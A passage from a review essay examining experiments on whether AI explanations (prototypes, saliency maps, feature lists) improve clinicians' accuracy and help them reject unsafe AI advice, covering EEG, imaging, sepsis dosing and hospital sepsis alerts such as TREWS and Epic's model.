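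The readers' comments are weak evidence that the bar chart mattered. One wrote, "It is useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the AI struggled most with finding comparable EEGs. Agreement between pairs of readers rose from 47% to 62%. This could have happened because the prototypes taught readers to recognise the same patterns, or because readers followed the same advice.

ProtoEEG-kNN, Tang and colleagues' network for epileptiform discharges, partly shows why two EEGs count as similar. It compares EEGs channel by channel instead of condensing the whole recording into a single direction, so a neurologist can see which electrodes most affected the comparison. It also adds measurements with plain meanings, such as the range and variance of the signal, to the features it has learned. It keeps every training recording as a possible match and shows only the closest ones.

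Four neurologists evaluated these matches and preferred them to those of existing methods. In comments published with the paper, one reviewer noted that the neurologists' scores were still quite low and that all the data came from a single dataset. To find out whether the matches help doctors catch the network's mistakes, the neurologists would have to diagnose EEGs with and without the matches.

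### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Isolating the effect of an explanation requires three conditions: no help, the prediction alone, and the prediction with its explanation. Barnett and colleagues did not test the prediction alone. They would have needed only one more stage, with readers seeing the bar chart without the prototype.

Medical imaging has more experiments of this kind. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In one of the more rigorous studies, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a network's prediction, and then with the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added.

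The prediction therefore added 5.2 percentage points. The saliency map added another 0.8, which was not statistically significant and amounts to about seven more correct answers across the 875 readings per arm. The neurosurgeons used the saliency map last, when they had the most practice, so the order should have favoured it. Without the middle arm, with the prediction alone, which the ProtoPMed-EEG experiment lacked, the whole gain of six points would have looked like a success for explained AI.

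Ud Din and colleagues count 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions as showing a positive effect. However, they accept either unaided clinicians or unexplained AI as the comparison, and their examples of a positive effect include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. So the 23 studies cannot all be evidence for explanations. The median study had ten clinicians, and they rated about 60% of the 51 studies in the review as having a high risk of bias.

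A second experiment found a small gain from the explanation itself. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The network was trained to recognise the visual signs that dermatologists use, and its explanation named a sign and outlined it on the picture. The dermatologists scored 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added (P = 0.013).

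Each dermatologist judged only 16 images, so a gain of 2.8 points is less than half an image per person. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. They all judged the images with the prediction alone first, then judged the same images in the same order with the explanation at least two weeks later. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but no group saw the prediction alone both times, so practice could account for some of the gain. Among the 25 dermatologists who took part on site with a dedicated eye-tracking device, the gain was 2.3 points and not significant.

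The explanation may also have worked partly by persuading the dermatologists to defer to the network. They agreed with the network in 644 of 753 readings without the explanation and in 658 with it. When a network is usually right, an explanation that makes people defer to it more often will raise their accuracy, even if it does not help them judge individual cases.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* avoids the problem of practice by using separate groups of radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 79.1% with unexplained predictions and 83.8% with explained ones, a difference of 4.7 points with a wide 95% confidence interval (1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. These averages imply that radiologists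 correctly cleared about 68% of healthy X-rays without explanations and 77% with them.

| Experiment | Alone | With the prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight non-experts, EEG | 47% | – | 71% |
| 35 neurosurgeons, brain scans | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| 76 dermatologists, skin images | – | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Radiologists in two groups, chest X-rays | – | 79.1% | 83.8% |

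Only the neurosurgeons' experiment has results in all three columns. In the three imaging studies, the explanation added between one and five points, far less than the 24 points in the EEG experiment. Most of those 24 points probably came from the prediction, but the imaging results do not prove it, because an untrained reader of EEGs may learn more from a matching example than a neurosurgeon learns from a heatmap.

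More detailed explanations can also reduce diagnostic accuracy. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) compares four versions of AI help for reading breast images. Clinicians were generally more accurate with any version than without AI, but about seven points less accurate with the two most detailed versions than with the simplest one.

The imaging study closest to a time series uses heart ultrasound clips, which show the heart moving. *Abstracts from the British Society of Echocardiography annual meeting 2025* describes an experiment in which clinicians looked for myocardial infarction in these clips. They saw a clip by itself, with a network's prediction, or with the prediction and a Grad-CAM heatmap, in random order. Although the network performed well, with an AUROC above 0.92 for each view of the heart, the researchers concluded that the heatmaps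 may not fit the way clinicians reason and could impair their diagnoses. This is only a conference abstract, but the experiment compared all three conditions.

Small effects are also hard to measure. If Barnett and colleagues repeated their experiment with the missing arm, again with eight readers and 100 EEGs each, and the readings were independent, they could reliably detect differences of about six points or more between the bar chart alone and the bar chart with a prototype. They would probably miss an effect the size of the dermatologists'. Detecting a difference of three points at an accuracy of around 85% would take roughly 2,200 readings per arm. Comparing each reader with themselves reduces that number, but then the order of the arms has to vary. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on AI advice about pneumonia, does this with its 85 clinical participants, who each work with bare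 predictions, saliency maps, written explanations, and both kinds of explanation together.

### The same comparison with biosignals

One recent experiment appears to show a large benefit from explanations of biosignals. In *An explainable deep learning framework for biosensing data interpretation in biomedical engineering*, Yang, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave six clinicians from cardiology and critical care 50 cases to diagnose. The clinicians' accuracy was 74.2% with the network's predictions alone and 83.5% when they also saw attention heatmaps, uncertainty scores and a plot of the patient's estimated state over time. They also became faster and more trusting.

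Yang and colleagues report a 12.5% improvement, which is the relative change; the absolute difference is 9.3 percentage points. They call the improvement significant but give no statistical test, and they do not mention the order of the two conditions or the time between them. If the clinicians saw the same 50 cases first without explanations and then with them, some of the improvement may have come from seeing each case twice.

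Accuracies of 74.2% and 83.5% are not possible if six clinicians each answered all 50 cases. Of the 300 answers, 222 correct would give 74.0% and 223 would give 74.3%. Similarly, 250 correct would give 83.3% and 251 would give 83.7%. Either some answers are missing or the figures contain an error.

The clinicians were also less accurate than the network, which was right 91.87% of the time on the dataset that supplied the cases. If the 50 cases were typical, the clinicians must have rejected a correct prediction in at least 18% of them when they saw no explanation, and in at least 8% when they did. The explanations could have produced this gain merely by persuading clinicians to follow the network. The study had no unaided arm, so it is unclear whether the network's advice helped them.

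Readers also cannot check what the cases were. The article describes the dataset as continuous recordings of heart rate, oxygen saturation and breathing from outpatients, but the reference it gives for the dataset is to an article on computer vision in biosensing. It describes the network inconsistently, first as a graph that links the sensors and later as a standard convolutional network with an LSTM. For these reasons, the 9.3 points are almost no evidence that explanations help.

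Sleep medicine offers a better test. Technicians read overnight recordings of the brain and body, and human experts must still fully review an algorithm's output. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) designed explanations to make that review easier. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) examines the related task of marking arousals, or brief interruptions of sleep. Experts used AI either from the start or as a quality check. They were more accurate and consistent when they had AI help, and the most reliable results came when they used explained AI as a quality check.

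The benefit required extra time, both for the explanations and for the quality check. The researchers therefore recommend explained AI when accuracy is critical and AI help from the start when speed matters more, with safeguards against relying on it too much. They measured accuracy against the same reference standard that the developers had used to train the AI, so readers who followed the AI more closely would move towards that standard even if the explanation had not improved their judgement. The result is encouraging, especially on how the timing of an explanation affects its value, but it needs repeating with a reference standard that the AI was not trained on.

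No published ECG experiment appears to compare readers who have only a deep network's prediction with readers who also have its explanation. Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, describe the step from explanation to clinical decision as a gap in the research. They were responding to work by Arends and colleagues, who computed more than 1.5 million attribution maps with 12 methods and found that the methods had limited reliability. According to *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review of 45 studies judged explainable ECG networks insufficiently validated for use.

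The ECG would be a good signal for testing whether explanations improve diagnostic accuracy, because cardiologists agree on where to look. Gumpfer and colleagues' network for ischaemia already has two explanation maps, one mostly inside the ST segment and the other almost entirely outside it. Researchers could give ECG readers no help, the prediction alone, or the prediction with one of the two maps. If readers did equally well with both maps, an explanation's agreement with the guidelines would be a poor predictor of whether it improves diagnosis.

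## Experiments with unsafe or wrong AI advice

An explanation that persuades clinicians to follow a network does harm when the network is wrong. Several research teams have measured this harm by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

Wrong AI advice can be very persuasive even without an explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

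A group at Imperial College London has run three studies of this kind on drug doses for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Intensive care doctors treat its effects on the circulation with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Giving far too much or too little of either can be fatal, but nobody knows the best dose for an individual patient, so doctors' choices vary widely.

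### What the AI Clinician recommends

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018, suggests a dose of each drug. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Its developers divided the records of 17,083 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III into four-hour blocks. Software then grouped blocks with similar measurements into 750 states.

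In each state the system can choose among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. It uses reinforcement learning, a method for finding actions that lead to a reward, to estimate how each action affects a patient's chance of survival, including the effect of later treatment. It recommends the action with the highest estimate. The system has the same kind of input as the intensive care networks in earlier sections, but it is not a deep network.

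Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) note in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* that the AI system's recommendations often conflict with clinicians' best understanding. One possible reason is bias in how researchers use old records to estimate the results of doses that the original doctors did not give.

In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues explained each recommendation by listing the five features whose values were closest to the average for the patient's assigned state. The list explains why the software assigned that state, but not why it recommends a particular dose for it. If a training error had led the software to recommend a dangerous dose for that state, the list would have been the same.

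### Dose changes among 86 doctors

Each of the 86 intensive care doctors in the experiment worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. For each case, they chose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. The cases came from a pool of 24 patients, and different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions. The table shows how much doses differed, in either direction, from those chosen by doctors who saw only the patient's data. Vasopressor doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

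| What the doctor saw besides the patient's data | Change in fluid dose | Change in vasopressor dose | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 83 s |
| Doses that other doctors had given similar patients | 70 ml/h | 0.04 | 83 s |
| The AI Clinician's doses | 90 ml/h | 0.05 | 79 s |
| The AI Clinician's doses and the five features | 85 ml/h | 0.05 | 83 s |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, and the explanation did not add to the change. The last two rows differ by only 5 ml/h, while the standard deviation within each condition was 60 to 83 ml/h. Because the measure ignores direction, chance differences between groups of doctors also count as changes, so some of the 90 ml/h would appear even if nobody had read the advice. This inflates all three rows, so the comparison between the two AI conditions is still fair. The experiment cannot show whether the advice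 improved treatment, because the cases had no agreed correct dose.

After the experiment, doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5, with an average of 2.22 among trainees and 1.97 among senior doctors. Neither these ratings nor the doctors' prior attitudes to AI correlated with how closely they had followed the explained advice. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that self-reports are a valid way to evaluate explanations.

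Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons why the explanation had no added effect. The advice alone may already have been as persuasive as it could be, the explanation may have been too basic, or doctors making a series of tiring decisions may have formed an early habit of using or ignoring it. Some doctors also commented that the listed features made no physiological sense.

Such averages leave out differences in how individual clinicians use advice. In a 2023 study also based on the AI Clinician, Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating real cases with its advice. Explanations increased the clinicians' confidence but apparently did not make them agree with the recommendations more often. Some clinicians ignored the system throughout, some relied on it, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others adapted the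 recommendations, for example by following one part and delaying another.

### A measure of influence

The Imperial group's two later studies asked each doctor for a dose before and after the advice appeared. This allowed the researchers to calculate a score, which they credit to Yaniv and colleagues:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advice − initial dose)

An influence score of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. If a doctor first prescribes 100 ml of fluid an hour, sees a recommendation of 300, and changes the dose to 150, the score is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25.

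The score is relative to the size of the disagreement. If the system had recommended 2,100 ml/h, an influence of 0.25 would have moved the same doctor to 600 ml/h, so equal scores can correspond to very different risks. The score is also undefined when the advice matches the initial dose, and unstable when the two are close. A low score is good only if the advice was bad, so researchers have to calculate the score separately for safe and unsafe advice.

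### Where doctors look when the advice is unsafe

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) moved the experiment into a simulated intensive care room with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Nineteen doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. Each examined six patients, prescribed both drugs, then saw a recommendation on a large screen and could change the doses.

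The researchers invented the recommendations. Four of the six were safe, and two were extreme over- or underdoses. Each came with four explanations:

- a sentence on how much better the system rated this dose than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the risk of death in the short term
- the five most important features
- the three past patients who had most influenced the system's training

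The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eyes stop moving and rest on something. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so doctors did notice that something was wrong. The explanations drew 94 and 75. This increase of a quarter was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated afterwards that their sample was too small to detect a difference there, so doctors may have paid some extra attention to the explanations.

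A larger limitation is that each patient's four explanations were identical whether the recommended dose was safe or dangerous. The researchers did this to keep the number of conditions manageable, and they acknowledge the weakness. Even a doctor who studied the explanations closely could not have used them to tell a safe dose from a dangerous one. The experiment therefore tests whether doctors turn to explanations when they are suspicious, but not whether a good explanation would have helped them.

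Doctors' ratings again did not match their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated explanations in general 3.2 but the list of past patients only 1.4. Yet they looked at that list 6.1 times as much as its size on the screen would predict, compared with 3.3 times for the features. The list had more text, so they may have needed longer to read it, which means gaze is not a clean measure of usefulness either. Doctors also blinked about twice as often when looking at the AI's display as when looking at the patient, the chart or the monitor, and more frequent blinking usually indicates lower concentration.

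### Who stopped the unsafe doses

The 19 doctors were part of a group of 38, half of whom had no usable eye-tracking data. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38, in 228 cases. After choosing their final doses, the doctors said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give the AI's recommended dose automatically.

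The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they would have let through about 13 of 76 dangerous doses and blocked about 44 of 152 acceptable ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract also counts doctors who did not stop the dose but asked for a senior colleague's opinion.

That higher figure assumes that the senior colleague would have caught the error, but nobody in the simulation gave a second opinion. Doctors had also asked for one in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so a request does not always mean that the doctor has spotted the danger. Requests were still more common after unsafe advice (57%) than after safe advice (36%). Doctors with less than five years of intensive care experience asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). The less experienced doctors stopped slightly fewer unsafe doses (79% against 83%),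 but the difference was not significant.

In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Almost all the doctors kept to their decision, but the nurse persuaded two junior doctors to accept a dangerous recommendation they had stopped. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen on a ward, where a consultant might be the one arguing.

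Unsafe advice also affected the doses that doctors prescribed. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses shifted by 40 ml/h after unsafe advice and 80 ml/h after safe advice. The influence score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but the same score corresponds to a larger dose change when the advice is extreme. The doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

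Several conditions made the danger easier to spot than it would be in a hospital. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have inflated the stopping rate. The doctors had no competing tasks, made only one decision per patient, and had committed to their own doses before seeing the AI's. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor any more after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they probably compared the recommendation with the opinion they had already formed. Every doctor saw the explanations, so the experiment did not measure the stopping rate without them.

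### Biased models and wrong recommendations in other fields

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a 2023 chest X-ray experiment that comes closer to testing whether a correct explanation can expose a faulty model. Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model relied on, which for the biased models could be an irrelevant sign such as low bone density.

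Clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of conditions correctly without AI. The normal models raised this by 2.9 percentage points alone and by 4.4 points with the heatmap. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points alone and by 9.1 points with the heatmap. The heatmap recovered 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval (−2.7 to 7.2) ranges from slightly more harm to a recovery of over half the loss.

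Here the explanation did contain the warning, but to use it clinicians had to notice that the colour lay over the bones, realise that thin bones suggest old age, and conclude that the model was using age as a shortcut. They would have to make similar inferences from a map that covers an entire ECG because the network has learned the hum of one machine.

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of explaining antidepressant recommendations to 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose drugs for fictional patients. The recommendations were simulated, and one in three was wrong. Experts had scored each drug as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 or 1 (best choice). Without a recommendation, clinicians scored 0.357 on average.

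| Explanation beside the recommendation | Score when it was correct | Score when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo: a statement that the advice was based on diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules from experts | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299, and none of the explanations raised it back to the level of clinicians working alone. Only the version with four features, which scored 0.262, was significantly below that level on its own. That score was not significantly different from the 0.298 without an explanation, so the result doesn't prove that feature lists make bad advice more dangerous, although people sometimes cite it as proof.

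Clinicians' opinions again did not match their behaviour. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Yet clinicians with greater familiarity rated the recommendations as more useful. They were also slightly less accurate, despite following the recommendations less often.

McCradden (2021) argued in a published reply, *When is accuracy off-target?*, that even the best system will sometimes be wrong, so clinicians must above all be able to recognise and reject its errors. She took the antidepressant results as a sign that explainability may not help them do so.

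The effect was much larger in a recent experiment with a large language model, software that answers questions in written text. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions before and after seeing the model's answer. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, physicians accepted the model's answer 34% of the time without a citation supporting it and 77% of the time with one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time without such a citation and 35% of the time with one.

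A citation is a reason to accept a model's answer, and physicians seem to have treated it as one, although it does not explain how the model reached the answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Other physicians judged afterwards which citations supported the answers, and a wrong answer that a source supports is probably more believable even without the citation.

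### Why an explanation may not warn

In the eye-tracking paper, Nagendran and colleagues describe the usual argument that a doctor who sees an unsafe recommendation will read the explanation, find it faulty or unconvincing, and so reject the advice. Any of these steps can fail. The simulated explanations contained no faults, and clinicians mostly missed the fault in the X-ray heatmaps.

People may not reject advice even when its faults are visible. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice had more influence on non-clinicians when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. The participants may have treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of good advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced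 physicians were more resistant to wrong advice.

Developers sometimes remove the warning themselves by making explanations more plausible. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes explanations built for a deep network that recommends insulin doses from hospital records. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the developers turned their objections into mathematical constraints.

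In one case, a patient's insulin before lunch fell from 6 to 3 units, and blood sugar after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation presented this rise as a reason to give less insulin, which is medically wrong. The constrained explanation presented it as a reason to give more. However, the constraints changed only the explanation, not the network. If the network really had lowered the dose because of the rise, the constrained explanation hid a dangerous error that the original had revealed.

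He and colleagues also tested the explanations on eight clinicians. The clinicians' doses differed from the dose chosen by an expert panel by an average of 1.14 units without help, 1.01 units when they saw the network's dose, and 0.89 units when they also saw the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 without help to 7.79 with the network's dose and 8.49 with the explanation as well.

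In ten further cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with scrambled ones. The benefit shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. This suggests that clinicians respond to the content of explanations and not only to their presence. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so doctors who rightly became less confident after reading a scrambled explanation may have lowered the score.

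Even a sound explanation can look wrong, because a system designed to improve on current practice will sometimes recommend unusual doses for unfamiliar reasons. Doctors then have to tell its discoveries from its errors, a problem Festor and colleagues call a "mysterious oracle dilemma".

### Better explanations and better tests

Supporters' strongest reply is that most of these experiments tested poor explanations. Nagendran and colleagues themselves describe feature importance as a basic form of explanation. A list of five features does not show what would happen at another dose, how certain the system is, or whether it has seen similar patients. This reply fully applies to the 2023 experiment, where the list had no connection to the dose. It is weaker for the simulated ward, where three of the four explanations were of other kinds, and for the X-ray experiment, where the heatmap highlighted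 the actual fault.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can be useful even if it only approximates a model's calculation, since doctors also rely on colleagues whose stated reasons do not match how they reached a judgement. Its main evidence is the chest X-ray experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, where radiologists with heatmaps were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

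This is the clearest evidence that explanations can protect clinicians from bad advice, and it is consistent with the whole gain coming from fewer false alarms. When the AI raises a false alarm, a radiologist can look where the heatmap points and see that there is no lesion. An ECG reader could check an ST segment the same way. A doctor who sees "lactate" beside a recommended vasopressor dose can check the lactate value but can't tell from it whether the dose is right.

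The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes another favourable study, in which explanations improved clinicians' overall performance when some recommendations were correct and others incorrect. The study's measure combined accepting correct advice with rejecting incorrect advice, so the score could rise even if clinicians became no better at catching errors.

Nagendran and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle more of the dispute. It would have six conditions, in which doctors receive safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. If good explanations protect against unsafe advice, doctors would reject more of it when the explanation is good than when it is poor or missing, without rejecting more safe advice.

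### Changing how the advice appears

Hatherley and colleagues also recommend cognitive forcing, which means designing software to make users think before they accept its output, for example by imposing a 30-second wait or asking for the doctor's own judgement first. Doctors in the simulated ward already had to prescribe before the recommendation appeared. This may have contributed as much to the 83% stopping rate as anything shown on the screen, though nobody has compared prescribing before and after the recommendation in that setting.

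Another way to encourage independent thought is to give less direct advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, giving 228 American critical care physicians up to six difficult cases each. Their system used a deep network to find similar past patients and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. It had done better than the original doctors overall across 6,928 patients, but significantly less well in some kinds of complex case.

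The physicians saw a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had rated the possible treatments for each case.

| What the physician saw | Best treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
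| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the system's advice. When the advice was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by keeping the recommended fluid dose and changing the vasopressor. That treatment was often the best one, so the system's mistakes in these six cases were mostly close to the right choice. Choosing a neighbouring treatment would help much less against the extreme doses in the Imperial simulation. These physicians' gain over physicians without advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

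The less direct formats, which the researchers had expected to protect independent judgement, did not help. Physicians shown several options chose from the list about as readily when the options were poor as when they were good. Those shown a list of treatments to avoid rejected good treatments because the list wrongly included them. Some physicians found conflicting options frustrating, and one thought the extra detail would slow people down as they tried to work out the reasons for the system's advice. A few who saw a single recommendation wrote that it had made them think harder about the patient, one because it felt like "someone else was watching over me".

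## Systems in hospital use and the rules on transparency

The doctors in the simulated dosing decisions had one patient at a time and no other work. On a ward, clinicians have other patients to care for when an alert appears, and they may never open the screen that explains it. The best-documented example in hospital use is TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University that an American community hospital began using in 2017.

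### What TREWS shows its users

TREWS monitors the measurements in a patient's electronic record and raises an alert when they suggest sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes it as a random forest, so it may not be a deep network, but it works on the same kind of clinical time series. The alert leads to a page where a doctor can confirm sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information arrives. The page also lists the measurements the model uses, with the patient's values, and marks the most important ones with a star.

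*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) explains how the software chose which values to star. It replaced each value with the population average and ranked the values by how much the predicted risk changed. This is a form of occlusion, so it can also miss the importance of redundant evidence. The stars came without numbers, so users could not see how much a value mattered. Because the ranking used the size of the change, a value that lowered the risk could apparently get a star too.

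Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. Most could not say how it differed from the hospital's previous alert, which applied fixed rules, and some wrongly assumed that TREWS also checked values against thresholds. They did not think understanding the logic behind an individual alert would change their decisions, and competing demands left them little time to look at feature importance. They trusted the system because they had watched it work on different patients, colleagues recommended it, or they knew of studies supporting it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in the validation study resembled their own.

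The clinicians could also check an alert at the bedside. After early feedback, the developers had made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so there was usually something to find. Bedside checks probably did more to expose false alarms than the stars did, but the wait reduced the warning time that a forecast is supposed to provide.

The interviews are weak evidence about the stars. They took place in one hospital, and all the clinicians saw the same display. The dosing experiments showed that clinicians are poor judges of what influences them, so the stars may have affected decisions without anyone noticing.

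### Did patients benefit?

Over two years in five hospitals, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital encounters and raised 31,591 alerts. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour. Henry and colleagues compare this with typical alert systems, whose users respond to 6% to 45% of alerts. TREWS caught 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the evaluated alerts turned out to be sepsis.

Adams and colleagues studied deaths in a larger set of over 590,000 encounters. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls this a trial, but it was a cohort study, in which nobody assigned patients to a quick or slow response. A doctor may respond late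 because the ward is overrun or the patient's illness is hard to recognise, and either could raise the risk of death. Both groups also had the same alert with the same stars, so the comparison cannot show what the stars contributed.

Some studies have used stronger designs. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, found only three that measured real-world effects: the TREWS study, a before-and-after study of a deep-learning alert, and a trial in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to an alert or usual care. Yao and colleagues' EAGLE trial (2021) randomised 120 American primary care teams and gave half of them a network's ECG-based result on whether the patient might have a weak left ventricle. In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) randomised nearly 16,000 hospital patients and,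 in one group, warned doctors when a network's ECG reading indicated a high risk of death.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TREWS cohort | Alerts acted on within three hours, and alerts left unaddressed | In-hospital deaths 3.3 points lower with a prompt response |
| Thai sepsis trial | Alert, and usual care | Antibiotics within an hour for 68%, against about 60% |
| EAGLE trial | ECG result, and usual care | New diagnoses of a weak ventricle within 90 days in 2.1%, against 1.6% |
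| Taiwanese trial | ECG warning, and usual care | Deaths within 90 days 3.6%, against 4.3% |

The Thai and American trials measured intermediate steps towards better health. The Taiwanese trial measured deaths, and is the best evidence here that a network reading a clinical time series can help patients. All three trials compared care with and without the software's output, so none shows that doctors needed an explanation to benefit from a good prediction.

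A simple alert may also be enough. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of alerts in general, pooled 18 studies and found a relative risk of death of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91) with an alert system. At the overall mortality of 14%, this would mean roughly 27 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Many such studies compare a hospital before and after it introduced an alert, and sepsis care may have improved during that time for other reasons.

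### When the alert follows the doctor

The sepsis model from Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, performed less well. In independent validation it had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. At these rates, it would find 33 of every 100 patients with sepsis and raise about 240 false alarms. The same calculation for TREWS gives 82 patients found and about 130 false alarms, though the hospitals and the definitions of sepsis differed.

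*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites another evaluation in which the Epic model's performance fell from 87% to 63% when it used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when it used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUROCs written as percentages, in which case 53% is close to guessing. The article concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion and not physiology. This probably explains part of the drop, and the model in RetainVis may also have learned clinicians' suspicion from test orders. But patients are also less ill before anyone suspects sepsis, so even a model that relied only on physiology would lose some accuracy.

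A faithful explanation could have helped here, though not necessarily at the bedside. If it had given the highest attributions to orders for blood cultures or antibiotics, a hospital's data team could have seen before buying the model that its alerts reflected what doctors already suspected. A nurse with 15 patients would be much less able to notice this. Staff at one large health system also acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and an explanation has no effect if nobody opens the alert.

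The same article attributes much of TREWS's success to the clinicians who helped design it. That is plausible, but the article also lists differences in training data, prediction target, setting and institutional support, and comparing only two systems can't show which of these five factors explain the result.

### ECG and EEG software

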